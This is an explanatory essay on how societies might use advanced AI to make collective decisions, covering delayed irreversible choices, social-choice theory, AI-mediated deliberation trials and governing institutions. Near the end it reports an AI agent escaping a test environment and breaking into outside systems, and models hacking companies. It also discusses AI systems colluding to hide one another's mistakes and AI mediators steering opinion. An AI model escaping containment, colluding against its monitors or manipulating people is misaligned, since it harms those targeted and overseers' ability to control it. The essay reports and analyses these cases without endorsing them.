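- A problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. Someone might use a moderately capable AI to seize a country, and any wiser AI that came later would then work for that person.
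- The chance to act may disappear. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate however fast AI thinks.
- Early work can affect who gets good advice and whether they use it. In 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in Britain and the United States could not easily use the best models available to the public.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The paper suggests that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. If the world's total grows to 1,000 units and a loser keeps only the 1 unit it has today, then on Drexler's logarithmic scale a guaranteed 200 units is better than a gamble on all 1,000 unless the chance of winning is above about 77 per cent (ln 200 / ln 1,000). A state that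 has already won no longer has this reason to share, so the two would have to sign early and find a way to hold the winner to its promise.

Suppose a society must choose between two permanent options, only one of which is good. If it decides today, it has a 60 per cent chance of choosing well. If it waits ten years for better advice, the chance rises to 90 per cent, but somebody may force the bad option on everyone in the meantime. Waiting is better as long as the chance of that is below one in three, because two-thirds of 90 is 60. A society can therefore gain a lot by preventing anyone from forcing a choice on it while it waits.

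The question of who should own other star systems can easily wait. Nobody can reach them yet, and a journey to most reachable galaxies would take billions of years, so a few decades of thought would make almost no difference. But nobody could catch a probe that had left at close to the speed of light. The paper therefore suggests an early agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least for a time or without wide approval. The solar system's own resources are more urgent, because a country that took them first could turn a brief technological lead into lasting dominance. The 2025 paper predicted major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had by then lasted nearly 60 years.

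The test gives a more awkward result for digital minds. Later researchers may understand much better whether they are conscious. But AI companies are already creating these systems, and if billions of AI workers became profitable property, their owners would have a strong reason to oppose any change. If AIs became a majority of voters, their voting rights would be just as hard to take back. These risks favour small protections that a government could later strengthen or remove, such as letting an AI end its own operation, over a permanent decision either way. Even a temporary rule could do harm, though, if large numbers of AI systems suffered while it was in force.

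### Utopia, protopia and viatopia

Putting off a decision still requires some idea of what to protect in the meantime. MacAskill describes utopians as people who decide what a perfect society would be like and aim for it, but many of the utopias designed since Plato now look like nightmares. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", which means fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. Kevin Kelly, the critic of "thinkism", calls a similar idea protopia.

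MacAskill's own proposal is viatopia, a state of society from which people are likely to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers climb to before they choose a route. He defines the "best feasible" outcome as one so good that there is only about one chance in 10,000 of doing better. A society is a viatopia if its prospects are worth at least half as much as a guarantee of that outcome. A society with a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible outcome and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would qualify, though he also wants the risk of catastrophe to be very low.

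To describe a viatopia, MacAskill borrows John Rawls's term "primary goods", which means things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. He suggests that societies have primary goods too, among them material abundance, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. He adds conditions for choosing well, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

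These attitudes lead to different policies on AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill said that a utopian might build a favourite moral theory into an AI and hand over control. Someone who tackles problems one by one might rush to build AI that could cure diseases. A person aiming for viatopia might wait longer for those cures to avoid being locked into a bad future.

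A reader of MacAskill's essay, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The comparison with travellers is a partial answer, because it is often easier to recognise a good viewpoint than the right destination. But some of the conditions for viatopia conflict, since MacAskill wants its institutions to be hard to overturn and also wants people to be free to change course. Another reader pointed out that people who solve problems one at a time already pursue abundance and peace. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that an AI that might soon kill everyone is an urgent problem by anyone's standards. The idea of viatopia therefore makes the most difference when a quick gain would close off later choices. MacAskill calls it a framework for organising thought.

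### How narrow is the target?

Viatopia also matters more if a very good future is hard to reach, as *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war, in a restored natural world where animals hardly suffer. It argues that even this future could miss most of what was possible. Its people might mistreat digital minds without realising it, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. They might also settle one planet when they could have filled a galaxy with flourishing lives, which matters enormously on some moral views and hardly at all on others.

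The two philosophers suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. If there are ten factors and a society scores 80 per cent on each, multiplying the scores gives only 11 per cent of the possible value, while averaging them would give 80 per cent. The same future can therefore look excellent or disappointing, depending on whether one serious flaw spoils everything else.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares making survival more likely with making the future better if people survive. Let S be the chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe, and F the value of the future if people survive, as a share of the best feasible value. If a catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value is S × F. With S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, which are close to MacAskill's own views, making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the best feasible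 value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, 36 times as much. He is less sure that anyone knows how to improve those futures, so he gives the two kinds of work roughly the same level of priority.

The 10 per cent is a personal judgement, and not a very stable one. MacAskill once put the figure below 1 per cent, then near 10, and later between 5 and 10. The measure also implies, on the narrow-target view, that a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future with a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better than many futures that seem wonderful, even if those were certain, which is hard to accept. Anyone who would refuse that gamble has reason to doubt either the narrow target or this way of measuring value. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not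 be barren, since our own world without its harm and pain might score no higher.

### The long reflection

If the target is narrow and nobody knows where it is, people might stop to think before they do anything irreversible. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) gives the Global Priorities Institute's definition of this idea, a period of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value. In Toby Ord's account, humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then reflect, and only then try to fulfil its potential. Ord suggested that the reflection might take centuries, and MacAskill once suggested a million years.

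The economist Robin Hanson attacked the plan in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argued that many small changes in how people live add up within decades to something extremely hard to reverse. To prevent this for centuries, a world government would have to control far more than nuclear weapons or dangerous viruses. People would get used to a static world and come to think it right. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

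A few reluctant groups could be enough to prevent a long reflection. If 20 blocs of countries all had to agree to it, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of agreement would be only 12 per cent. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker writes that reaching a long reflection might itself require an irreversible political choice, such as accepting one dominant power. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* questions whether a world without competition would be good at finding the truth, and notes that Japan made no great advance of this kind during its centuries of isolation.

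In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord responds to the charge of world government by saying that the world may need only enough binding rules to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as just one possible viatopia, and thinks it might not take long with superintelligent help. In these replies, both give up much of the original plan. Hanson's case is strong against halting nearly all permanent change for millennia, but much weaker against a 30-year ban on interstellar probes that lapses unless countries renew it. A small group that wanted to keep such a ban for ever would need everyone else's agreement.

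### The people who would die waiting

Delay can also lead to deaths. The United Nations estimates that a little over 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent most deaths from disease and old age, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we count only the interests of people who already exist.

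Whether delaying superintelligence by a year would save lives depends on how much safer the delay makes it. Suppose superintelligence would either save everyone alive when it arrived or kill them all. About 0.75 per cent of the world's eight billion people die each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, a year's delay saves lives among people alive today only if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points, to below 19.4 per cent. Safety researchers might manage that in a year when they were learning quickly, but probably not every year for decades. On these assumptions, the deaths during a delay are a much stronger argument against a very long delay than against a short one in which researchers learn quickly.

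The answer changes if future generations count. As *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* explains, Bostrom argued in his earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* that avoiding extinction matters far more than speeding up progress, because extinction would also prevent every life that might have followed. In an introductory note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the paper leaves this perspective out. In *Full speed ahead*, a review of the paper, Olle Häggström nevertheless calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

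The deaths are a reason not to delay medicine, or AI if medicine depends on it. Nobody now alive would die from leaving distant galaxies alone or postponing a world constitution, so a society could cure diseases as fast as possible while keeping those decisions open.

### Who keeps the options open?

Somebody would still have to stop the people who refused to wait. An authority strong enough to prevent every launch or every dangerous AI project might also be strong enough to rule. Mathers noticed that MacAskill didn't discuss concentrated power in his essay. In the later interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill firmly supported spreading power widely, but acknowledged that many people who worry about extinction prefer to concentrate it. They reason that if any of a hundred groups could release a deadly virus, the world would be safer with fewer such groups.

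MacAskill gives two reasons for disagreeing. A single ruler probably has mistaken moral views and, without equals to argue with, is less likely to correct them. The people who win absolute power are also not a random sample, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao showed. But he admits that spreading power also carries a serious danger. His biggest worry about the approach is that someone could threaten to do terrible things unless others met their demands.

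Locking in a procedure is safer than locking in a ruler or a doctrine. MacAskill's example is the convention that drafted the US Constitution, where about 40 people argued for three months and agreed on a system that later generations could amend. The same people could have given one family absolute power, which would also have been hard to reverse but would not have let people correct later mistakes.

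### If people never agree

A procedure that lets better arguments win helps only if people can tell which arguments are better. Wei Dai, another reader of MacAskill's essay, doubted that most people can and thought AI might make things worse. Dai also suspected that people often adopt moral views to gain status, which few would admit.

Forethought's essay also argues that people are unlikely to agree on the right moral view and act on it, even with superintelligent advisers. If there are objective moral truths, most people may find them too strange to want to follow. If there are none, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Greater wealth may not make people more generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion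 a year, or 6 per cent of those earnings.

People who disagree can sometimes both get nearly everything they want. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia close to home, while a minority wants to create as many happy lives as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and MacAskill thinks each might get 99.99 per cent of what it would choose if it ruled alone. Such compromises are his main hope for a near-best future because they don't require either side to persuade the other.

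It works much less well for groups that want the same resources for different purposes. Two groups might both want to fill the universe with happy beings but disagree about what happiness is. Unless both groups consider some kind of life more than half as good as their own ideal, their best option is to split the galaxies, and each will think the other's half is largely wasted.

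## How could people who disagree choose goals together?

Groups that want different things can sometimes split what they have and act separately, but often they have to make one decision together. AI could predict what each option would lead to, and perhaps even how each person would vote, but it couldn't settle whose wishes should count for more. Part of the problem would remain even if everyone agreed that all wishes count equally.

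### Condorcet's cycle

Suppose a society has three equally large groups and must choose which problem its AI should tackle first.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disease | Energy | Nature restoration |
| B | Energy | Nature restoration | Disease |
| C | Nature restoration | Disease | Energy |

Groups A and C prefer work on disease to work on energy, A and B prefer energy to nature restoration, and B and C prefer nature restoration to disease. Whichever goal the society chooses, two-thirds of its people would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this kind of cycle in 1785.

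Whoever decides the order of the votes can then decide the result. If people vote first between disease and energy, disease wins that vote but loses the next one to nature restoration. If they vote first between energy and nature restoration, disease wins in the end, and if they vote first between nature restoration and disease, energy does.

Nobody in this example is mistaken or badly informed, so better advice would break the cycle only by changing what somebody wanted. But cycles need not be common. If each group picked one of the six possible rankings at random, a cycle would appear about once in 18 times.

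### Arrow's theorem

Other voting methods avoid cycles but have different faults. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet five conditions that each look reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out roughly as follows:

- The method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking of the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
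- If everyone prefers one option to another, the society's ranking does too.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.
- How the society ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With more than two options, every method breaks at least one of these conditions. Voting on pairs of options breaks the second, as Condorcet's cycle shows. A points system breaks the last. Suppose each group gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, so that all three goals tie on three points. If group A then moves energy above disease and changes nothing else, disease falls to two points, energy rises to four and nature restoration stays at three. Nature restoration now ranks above disease, although no group has changed how it ranks those two.

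A more intelligent AI could not find a way round this, because the theorem covers every possible method and already assumes that the method has everyone's exact ranking.

Arrow's theorem is narrower than the conclusion some political theorists, following William Riker, draw from it, that "the will of the people" is an illusion. Majority voting meets all the theorem's conditions when there are only two options. It also works well when people's preferences follow a simple pattern. For example, if three equal groups want to spend 2, 5 and 8 units on energy, and each prefers amounts closer to its own, then 5 beats every other amount. The theorem also concerns rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone feels. Arrow left that out because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. Letting people grade the options is a way around the theorem, according to the encyclopedia, but it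 gives them a reason to exaggerate.

### Ten units of computing power

Now suppose the groups are unequal, with 60 per cent of people wanting AI to work on disease, 25 per cent on energy and 15 per cent on nature restoration. They have ten units of computing power to share, and each person cares only about how many units go to their own goal.

The disease group can take all ten units by majority vote. The other 40 per cent get nothing, and will get nothing next year either if people's views stay the same. If no group has a majority, a vote on shares may never settle. With three equal groups, the first two might agree to take five units each. The third could then offer the first group six units and keep four, and the second could respond by offering the third more than four.

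Proportional division gives the groups 6, 2.5 and 1.5 units. Each group runs its own projects, so nobody has to persuade anybody else. But if restoring nature takes at least two units to achieve anything, the smallest group's 1.5 are wasted. Projects that help everyone, such as open scientific data, may also get too little support, as they do in a market.

A third method treats the decision as a bargain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the deal with the highest product of their utilities, meaning the benefit each receives. The same rule works for larger numbers. If there are 100 people, and each person's utility is the number of units his or her group gets, they should maximise

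x⁶⁰ × y²⁵ × z¹⁵, where x + y + z = 10

Giving a group slightly more raises the product in proportion to its number of people divided by the units it already has. So the product is highest when that ratio is the same for every group, which happens at 6, 2.5 and 1.5 units, since 60/6, 25/2.5 and 15/1.5 all equal 10.

Adding the utilities would give everything to the disease group, because each extra unit benefits 60 people there and at most 25 elsewhere. Multiplying them prevents this, since the product falls to zero if anyone gets nothing. Multiplying also avoids Arrow's worry about comparing different people's feelings, because if one person doubled all the numbers measuring his own benefit, the product would double for every deal and the best deal would stay the same.

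Bargaining leads to the proportional result in this example, but the two methods differ when groups have something in common. Suppose engineers could design power stations that need so little land that forests can grow back around them. If the two smaller groups pooled their four units on this, and each valued the work 70 per cent as much as its own favourite project, each would get the equivalent of 2.8 units. That is more than the 2.5 or 1.5 units they would have separately, and the disease group would lose nothing. Cheap intelligence could help a great deal in finding such projects, because the search is cognitive labour.

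Bargaining also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Under Nash's rule, people choose the agreement that gives the largest product of their gains over that fallback. If the disease group could take four units without anyone's consent, only the other six would be open to bargaining.

| Rule | Disease (60%) | Energy (25%) | Nature (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest sum of utilities | 10 | 0 | 0 |
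| Proportional division | 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Highest product, nobody has a fallback | 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Highest product, disease group can take 4 alone | 7.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

If the disease group could take all ten units by a vote, it would have no reason to bargain. Bargaining protects a minority only when something limits what the majority can do alone, such as a constitution or a resource that only the minority controls. A group can also get a better deal by threatening to leave the others worse off if talks fail. And groups may hide what they would accept, which can prevent worthwhile deals even when AI agents negotiate for them.

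### When only one choice can hold

People can pursue different goals side by side if they can divide the resources and if one group's project doesn't spoil another's. They can usually divide computing power, money and laboratory time. But some decisions apply to everyone. If the disease group wants to release modified mosquitoes to wipe out a species that carries malaria, and the nature group objects, the society can't release them for only 60 per cent of its people. Similarly, a country can't have two voting laws for AI systems, and the world can't have two average temperatures.

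Groups can still share power over such decisions by taking turns. Over 20 separate decisions of similar importance, the three groups could have the final say on 12, five and three. Each could save its turns for the decisions it cared about most, so the nature group might decide about the mosquitoes and leave hospital rules to others. For a single decision, a lottery could share power in the same proportions by giving the groups 60, 25 and 15 per cent chances of having the final say. But a lottery is a poor way to make an irreversible choice, because it would carry a 15 per cent chance of permanently imposing the smallest group's wish on everyone.

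Sometimes the groups can find an option that both accept. The disease group wants fewer deaths from malaria, and if a cheap vaccine would prevent them just as well, the two sides no longer disagree about what to do. They are more likely to find such an option by talking than by voting.

### Citizens' assemblies

The methods so far take people's wishes as given, but deliberation, or careful joint discussion, can change them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old system considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient would gain, and critics thought it might be unfair to older people. After many rounds of public consultation with patients and experts, the country adopted a formula that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups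 praised the formula, but the process took 20 years.

A citizens' assembly is a more organised kind of deliberation. Radio New Zealand's *Citizens assemblies* (2026) reports that Mika Hervel, a speaker at a forum on democracy in New Zealand's Parliament, compared it to a jury. Organisers choose people at random so that the group matches the population, give them evidence and experts to question, and ask them for recommendations. Random selection brings in people who might not volunteer for a public hearing.

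Assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026). They can easily miss small minorities. If organisers chose 100 people purely at random, there would be a 37 per cent chance of missing a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. Research on how well assemblies work is mixed. Discussion can bring people together or drive them apart, and it can lead to better or worse decisions.

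The political scientist James Fishkin describes a "trilemma" in which it is hard to include everyone, treat them equally and have them think carefully, all at once. A national vote achieves the first two, and an assembly achieves the last two. Because AI can read thousands of opinions in minutes, several teams have tried to use it to achieve all three.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people will reach agreement if they reason together under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

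Groups of about five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system then used these predicted rankings to simulate an election. The group voted on the leading drafts and criticised the winner, and the system revised it. Arrow's theorem applies to the simulated election too. Its voting rule always produces a ranking, but how it ranks two drafts can depend on which other drafts are included.

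In one experiment, one member of each of 75 groups was trained to act as a mediator and promised a bonus for writing popular statements. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and it shows little about how the machine would compare with a professional.

People's opinions also moved closer together after AI mediation. The team measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other. This gap grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. People who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. The AI's statements included minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of divided groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29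 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

The team also ran a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert evidence, and the machine can't check facts, so a group that starts with false beliefs may agree on them. No independent team seems to have published a replication.

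### Writing rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic let members of the public help choose the principles for an AI model. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The group was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements, and could add their own, on a website called Polis. Polis groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree.

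Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) presents the project as a response to the growing view that developers should not decide alone how their models behave. It reports that the public agreed with parts of the company's own list of principles and had different preferences elsewhere. Anthropic then trained a model on the public's version, so the project went further than most consultations. But the participants were choosing rules for a chatbot that Anthropic had already decided to build, and nobody asked them whether the company's computing power should go to chatbots or to work on malaria.

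### Statements that represent everyone

A single group statement may hide disagreement that decision-makers need to see. Generative social choice instead produces a short list of statements that together represent the range of opinion. In the version from *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and Parkes, 2023), AI drafts the statements and predicts how much each person would agree with them, and a procedure with mathematical guarantees selects the list. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), compares the selection to electing a committee, with the statements as candidates.

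The basic guarantee is called justified representation. If five statements are chosen for 100 people, then among any 20 people who all support the same statement, at least one must support one of the five chosen. In the earlier example, this guarantee would cover the energy group, which has 25 people, but not the nature group, which has 15. With seven statements, the threshold falls to 15 people, so the nature group would be covered too.

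Fish and colleagues tried this on abortion policy with 100 Americans chosen to represent the country. With five statements, 84 of them felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, which is impressive on such a divisive subject. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) called it the only such method with a proven guarantee of representation. The proof assumes that the AI predicts people's views correctly, which only experiments can confirm. People also still need a way to choose between the five statements, or to divide a budget among them.

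### Newer trials

Two large experiments published in 2026 tested AI in live discussions, with rather different results.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI only before the discussion. They randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes talking to a chatbot about their own reasoning, writing down their thoughts alone, or watching an unrelated video. The chatbot asked what people knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might think. Groups of three then discussed a policy, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. Groups that had talked to the chatbot gave better reasons and showed more respect for counterarguments. The average chatbot group scored higher for discussion quality than about 62 per cent of the groups that had watched the video. The gain was largest in groups that disagreed.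 However, the same AI model was both the chatbot and the grader, though the team checked a sample of its grades against those of people and another model.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested AI facilitators in live discussions in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. In groups of three, 879 participants discussed how to divide real donations, $7,200 in all, between charities, with five minutes for each discussion. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, yet people preferred having them. Participants said they felt more included, but the transcripts showed that contributions were no more equal. Longer discussions might have gone differently. Still, the trial shows that whether people like a process is a poor guide to whether it is fair.

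Local government has begun to use these tools as well. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the British think tank Demos, describes a trial with Camden Council in London. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. Then 41 of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough, discussed the subject in three online sessions. Some disliked the audio-only rooms because they wanted to see one another. The organisers then put the resulting ideas back to the wider public. Demos wrote its account before the final stage, so we can't tell from it whether the council changed its policy.

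Many people may not want AI involved at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. They had not seen what such a system produces, and Parisi's participants liked it after trying it. But if sceptics don't take part, even a well-run assembly will no longer represent the public.

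### Who sets the question?

Condorcet's cycle shows how much power people have when they set the order of the votes, and those who choose the question have even more. Camden asked residents what mattered to them in care, not whether care should get more money than housing. DeepMind's team used AI to generate its questions and removed those likely to provoke offensive replies. Both choices were sensible, but each kept some disagreements from being discussed. Letting participants choose the agenda could help, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that large online discussions could set it for a later assembly.

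Some critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by the scholar Volpe that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's theory, in which people should be free to reason together without having to agree. Tessler and colleagues (2026) reply that common ground can include a clear statement of what a group still disagrees about. This is a good answer if designers ask for such statements, because rewarding a system only for approval gives it a reason to produce something bland.

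### Do AI mediators steer people?

In the charity experiment, AI facilitators changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, but overall agreement did not change. In a $1 billion budget, a shift of that size would move $55 million. Participants trusted the process more in the same conditions where the AI influenced the result.

An AI can steer people without anyone intending it to. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) found that an AI preparing people for mediation affirmed what they said in 37 per cent of its messages, while human mediators did so in 19 per cent. People who talked to the AI then rated their issues as slightly more important than before. Those who talked to a human rated them as less important, which would make compromise easier. The team then rewrote the AI's instructions so that it challenged people more.

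A small bias in an AI system can matter more when the system talks to millions of people. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined a feature on the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain posts. It found that the feature leaned towards the anti-abortion side when explaining posts about abortion, and traced this to one part of X's instructions to the model. The paper's mathematical model shows how such biases can grow as people influence one another.

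DeepMind's team had checked whether the AI was steering people. In the virtual assembly, separate groups often changed their views in the same direction, which could mean that they had found the same good arguments or that the same AI had pushed them all. Groups whose statements leaned one way were not clearly more likely to move that way, which counts against steering but doesn't rule out a small effect. In the self-reflection trial, people who used the chatbot tended to change their minds after talking to it, whereas the others tended to do so after the group discussion. The chatbot may have helped its users reflect, or it may have influenced their views.

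As safeguards, the defenders propose letting people see and correct the AI's predictions of their views, and letting human mediators edit its drafts. For a large town, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each, and then combining the tables in two further steps. Residents could check the statement at every stage. But Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that AI summaries underrepresent minority views. If each of the three stages removed a fifth of a minority's remaining influence, about half would be left.

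Enríquez and colleagues prefer AI that finds points of agreement in what people have written to AI that writes the agreement for them, and they want to keep AI at a distance from formal decisions. *Habermolt* (2026) instead explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because human attention limits the size of any discussion in which participants still have to read, write and come back. Representatives would save time, but people who sent one would miss the discussion that might have changed their minds.

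### Does the result bind anyone?

Most of these exercises are only advisory, so a government can ignore an assembly whose conclusions it dislikes. DeepMind's team says its machine is not meant to produce binding policies and that people should be able to reject what it proposes.

Making the results binding would create a different problem, because the Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they really think. If billions depended on the group statement, some people would exaggerate their views, and might learn with practice which exaggerations work. The experiments so far had small stakes or none, so they can't show how well the system would work when the stakes are high. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask whether people would still take part in good faith. An intermediate option is to require a government to respond publicly to each recommendation. This would give an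 assembly some influence, but people would gain less by manipulating it than if its decisions were binding.

### The people who are not there

The Habermas Machine experiments included only UK residents, even when they discussed who should be allowed into the country. Anthropic asked only Americans about rules for a model that people elsewhere might use. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign calls for community assemblies and worldwide citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. AI translation would make worldwide deliberation easier. But Enríquez and colleagues note that language models tend to express values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, so the models may misrepresent people from elsewhere.

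Animals and future people can't take part. An AI could write a statement on their behalf, but the Habermas Machine improves its statements through criticism from the people they describe, which these groups can't give. Equal shares don't help much either. If future people outnumber the living by ten to one, everyone alive today would get about 0.9 of the ten units between them. A society could instead appoint trustees to argue for both groups, or reserve part of the budget for them. For future people, it could also require much wider agreement before doing anything they couldn't undo, such as wiping out a species.

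## What institutions would be needed, and how could they fail?

A citizens' assembly can recommend that AI work on malaria first, but other bodies would have to supply the computing power, check the results and stop anything dangerous. Most bodies that could do this already exist in some form, but they work slowly and depend on AI companies for information and equipment. Giving them more power would also make them more useful to anyone who wanted to rule.

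### Six jobs

Suppose a country decides to use cheap intelligence to end malaria. Somebody has to set the agenda by putting malaria ahead of other problems. Research teams need computing power and laboratories, which somebody must take from other uses. Experts have to check that a new vaccine works. If one team plans to release mosquitoes that could wipe out a species, an authority must be able to forbid or halt the release. Somebody has to share the gains by paying for patients who can't afford the vaccine. People also need a way to revise the plan if it proves mistaken.

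| Job | Nearest existing body | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the agenda | Parliaments; between countries, the UN's yearly dialogue on AI | Control over what companies work on; at the UN, any power to bind its members |
| Allot computing power and laboratories | Public research funders, such as the US Department of Energy | Enough computing power of their own |
| Check results | Journals and drug regulators; for AI models, Britain's AI Security Institute | Enough reviewers; for the institute, a legal right to see the models |
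| Forbid or halt | Drug and nuclear regulators | Authority over AI models |
| Share the gains | National tax and welfare systems | Reach across borders, and a source of revenue that would survive a collapse in wages |
| Revise earlier decisions | Courts and parliaments | Speed, and a routine for reopening decisions that nobody has challenged |

Public bodies are especially weak at allocating computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries. A world body that chose to work on malaria would have to ask two governments and a few companies for the computing power to do so.

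### Drexler's plan for organising AI

Drexler thinks people can give AI very large jobs without handing control to any one system. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he proposes dividing the work as large organisations already do. Applied to malaria, his plan would have four steps:

1. Several AI systems compete to write plans and criticise one another's. One might propose a vaccine, another better bed nets, and another the mosquitoes.
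2. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that point out problems and explain the trade-offs.
3. Specialised systems carry out limited tasks. One might have three weeks and $2 million of computing power to design 50 possible vaccines, with no authority to order laboratory work.
4. Other systems monitor the results, and people use what they learn to revise the plan or the goal itself.

Drexler points out that people reached the Moon this way, although nobody involved understood the whole project. He also argues that limited tasks give an AI little reason to seek power. A system that has to finish a design on time and within budget does better by using fewer resources.

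The systems might still collude, for example if a critic hid a planner's mistake. Drexler proposes giving them opposing roles, training them differently and restricting how they communicate. His approach does not require every system to be trustworthy, because the others should catch one that isn't. This works less well if the systems share blind spots, which is likely if they are all copies of one model.

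It also requires limits that hold in practice. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including the AI software platform Hugging Face (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test, so the case is weak evidence about how a well-guarded system would behave. That month Anthropic also disclosed that its models had hacked three companies, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test connected to the internet. A government agency could make the same kind of mistake.

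*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an essay by an admirer who has read him for over a decade, lists questions that Drexler gives little attention. They include when people would want independent agents anyway, what happens if only a few companies can afford the largest models, which of AI's effects will come first, and how such a world could go badly wrong. The first two bear directly on his plan. A business that waits for people to review each step may lose customers to a rival that gives the whole job to a single agent, and competition between planners is of little use if one company supplies them all.

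Drexler's plan also leaves open who the human decision-makers are. A dictator could choose among competing plans just as easily as a parliament could.

### A missile crisis in 31 hours

People need time to choose well, and they may not have it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the real negotiations and later wrote that if those involved had had to decide within 24 hours, they would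 probably have taken a very different and far riskier course.

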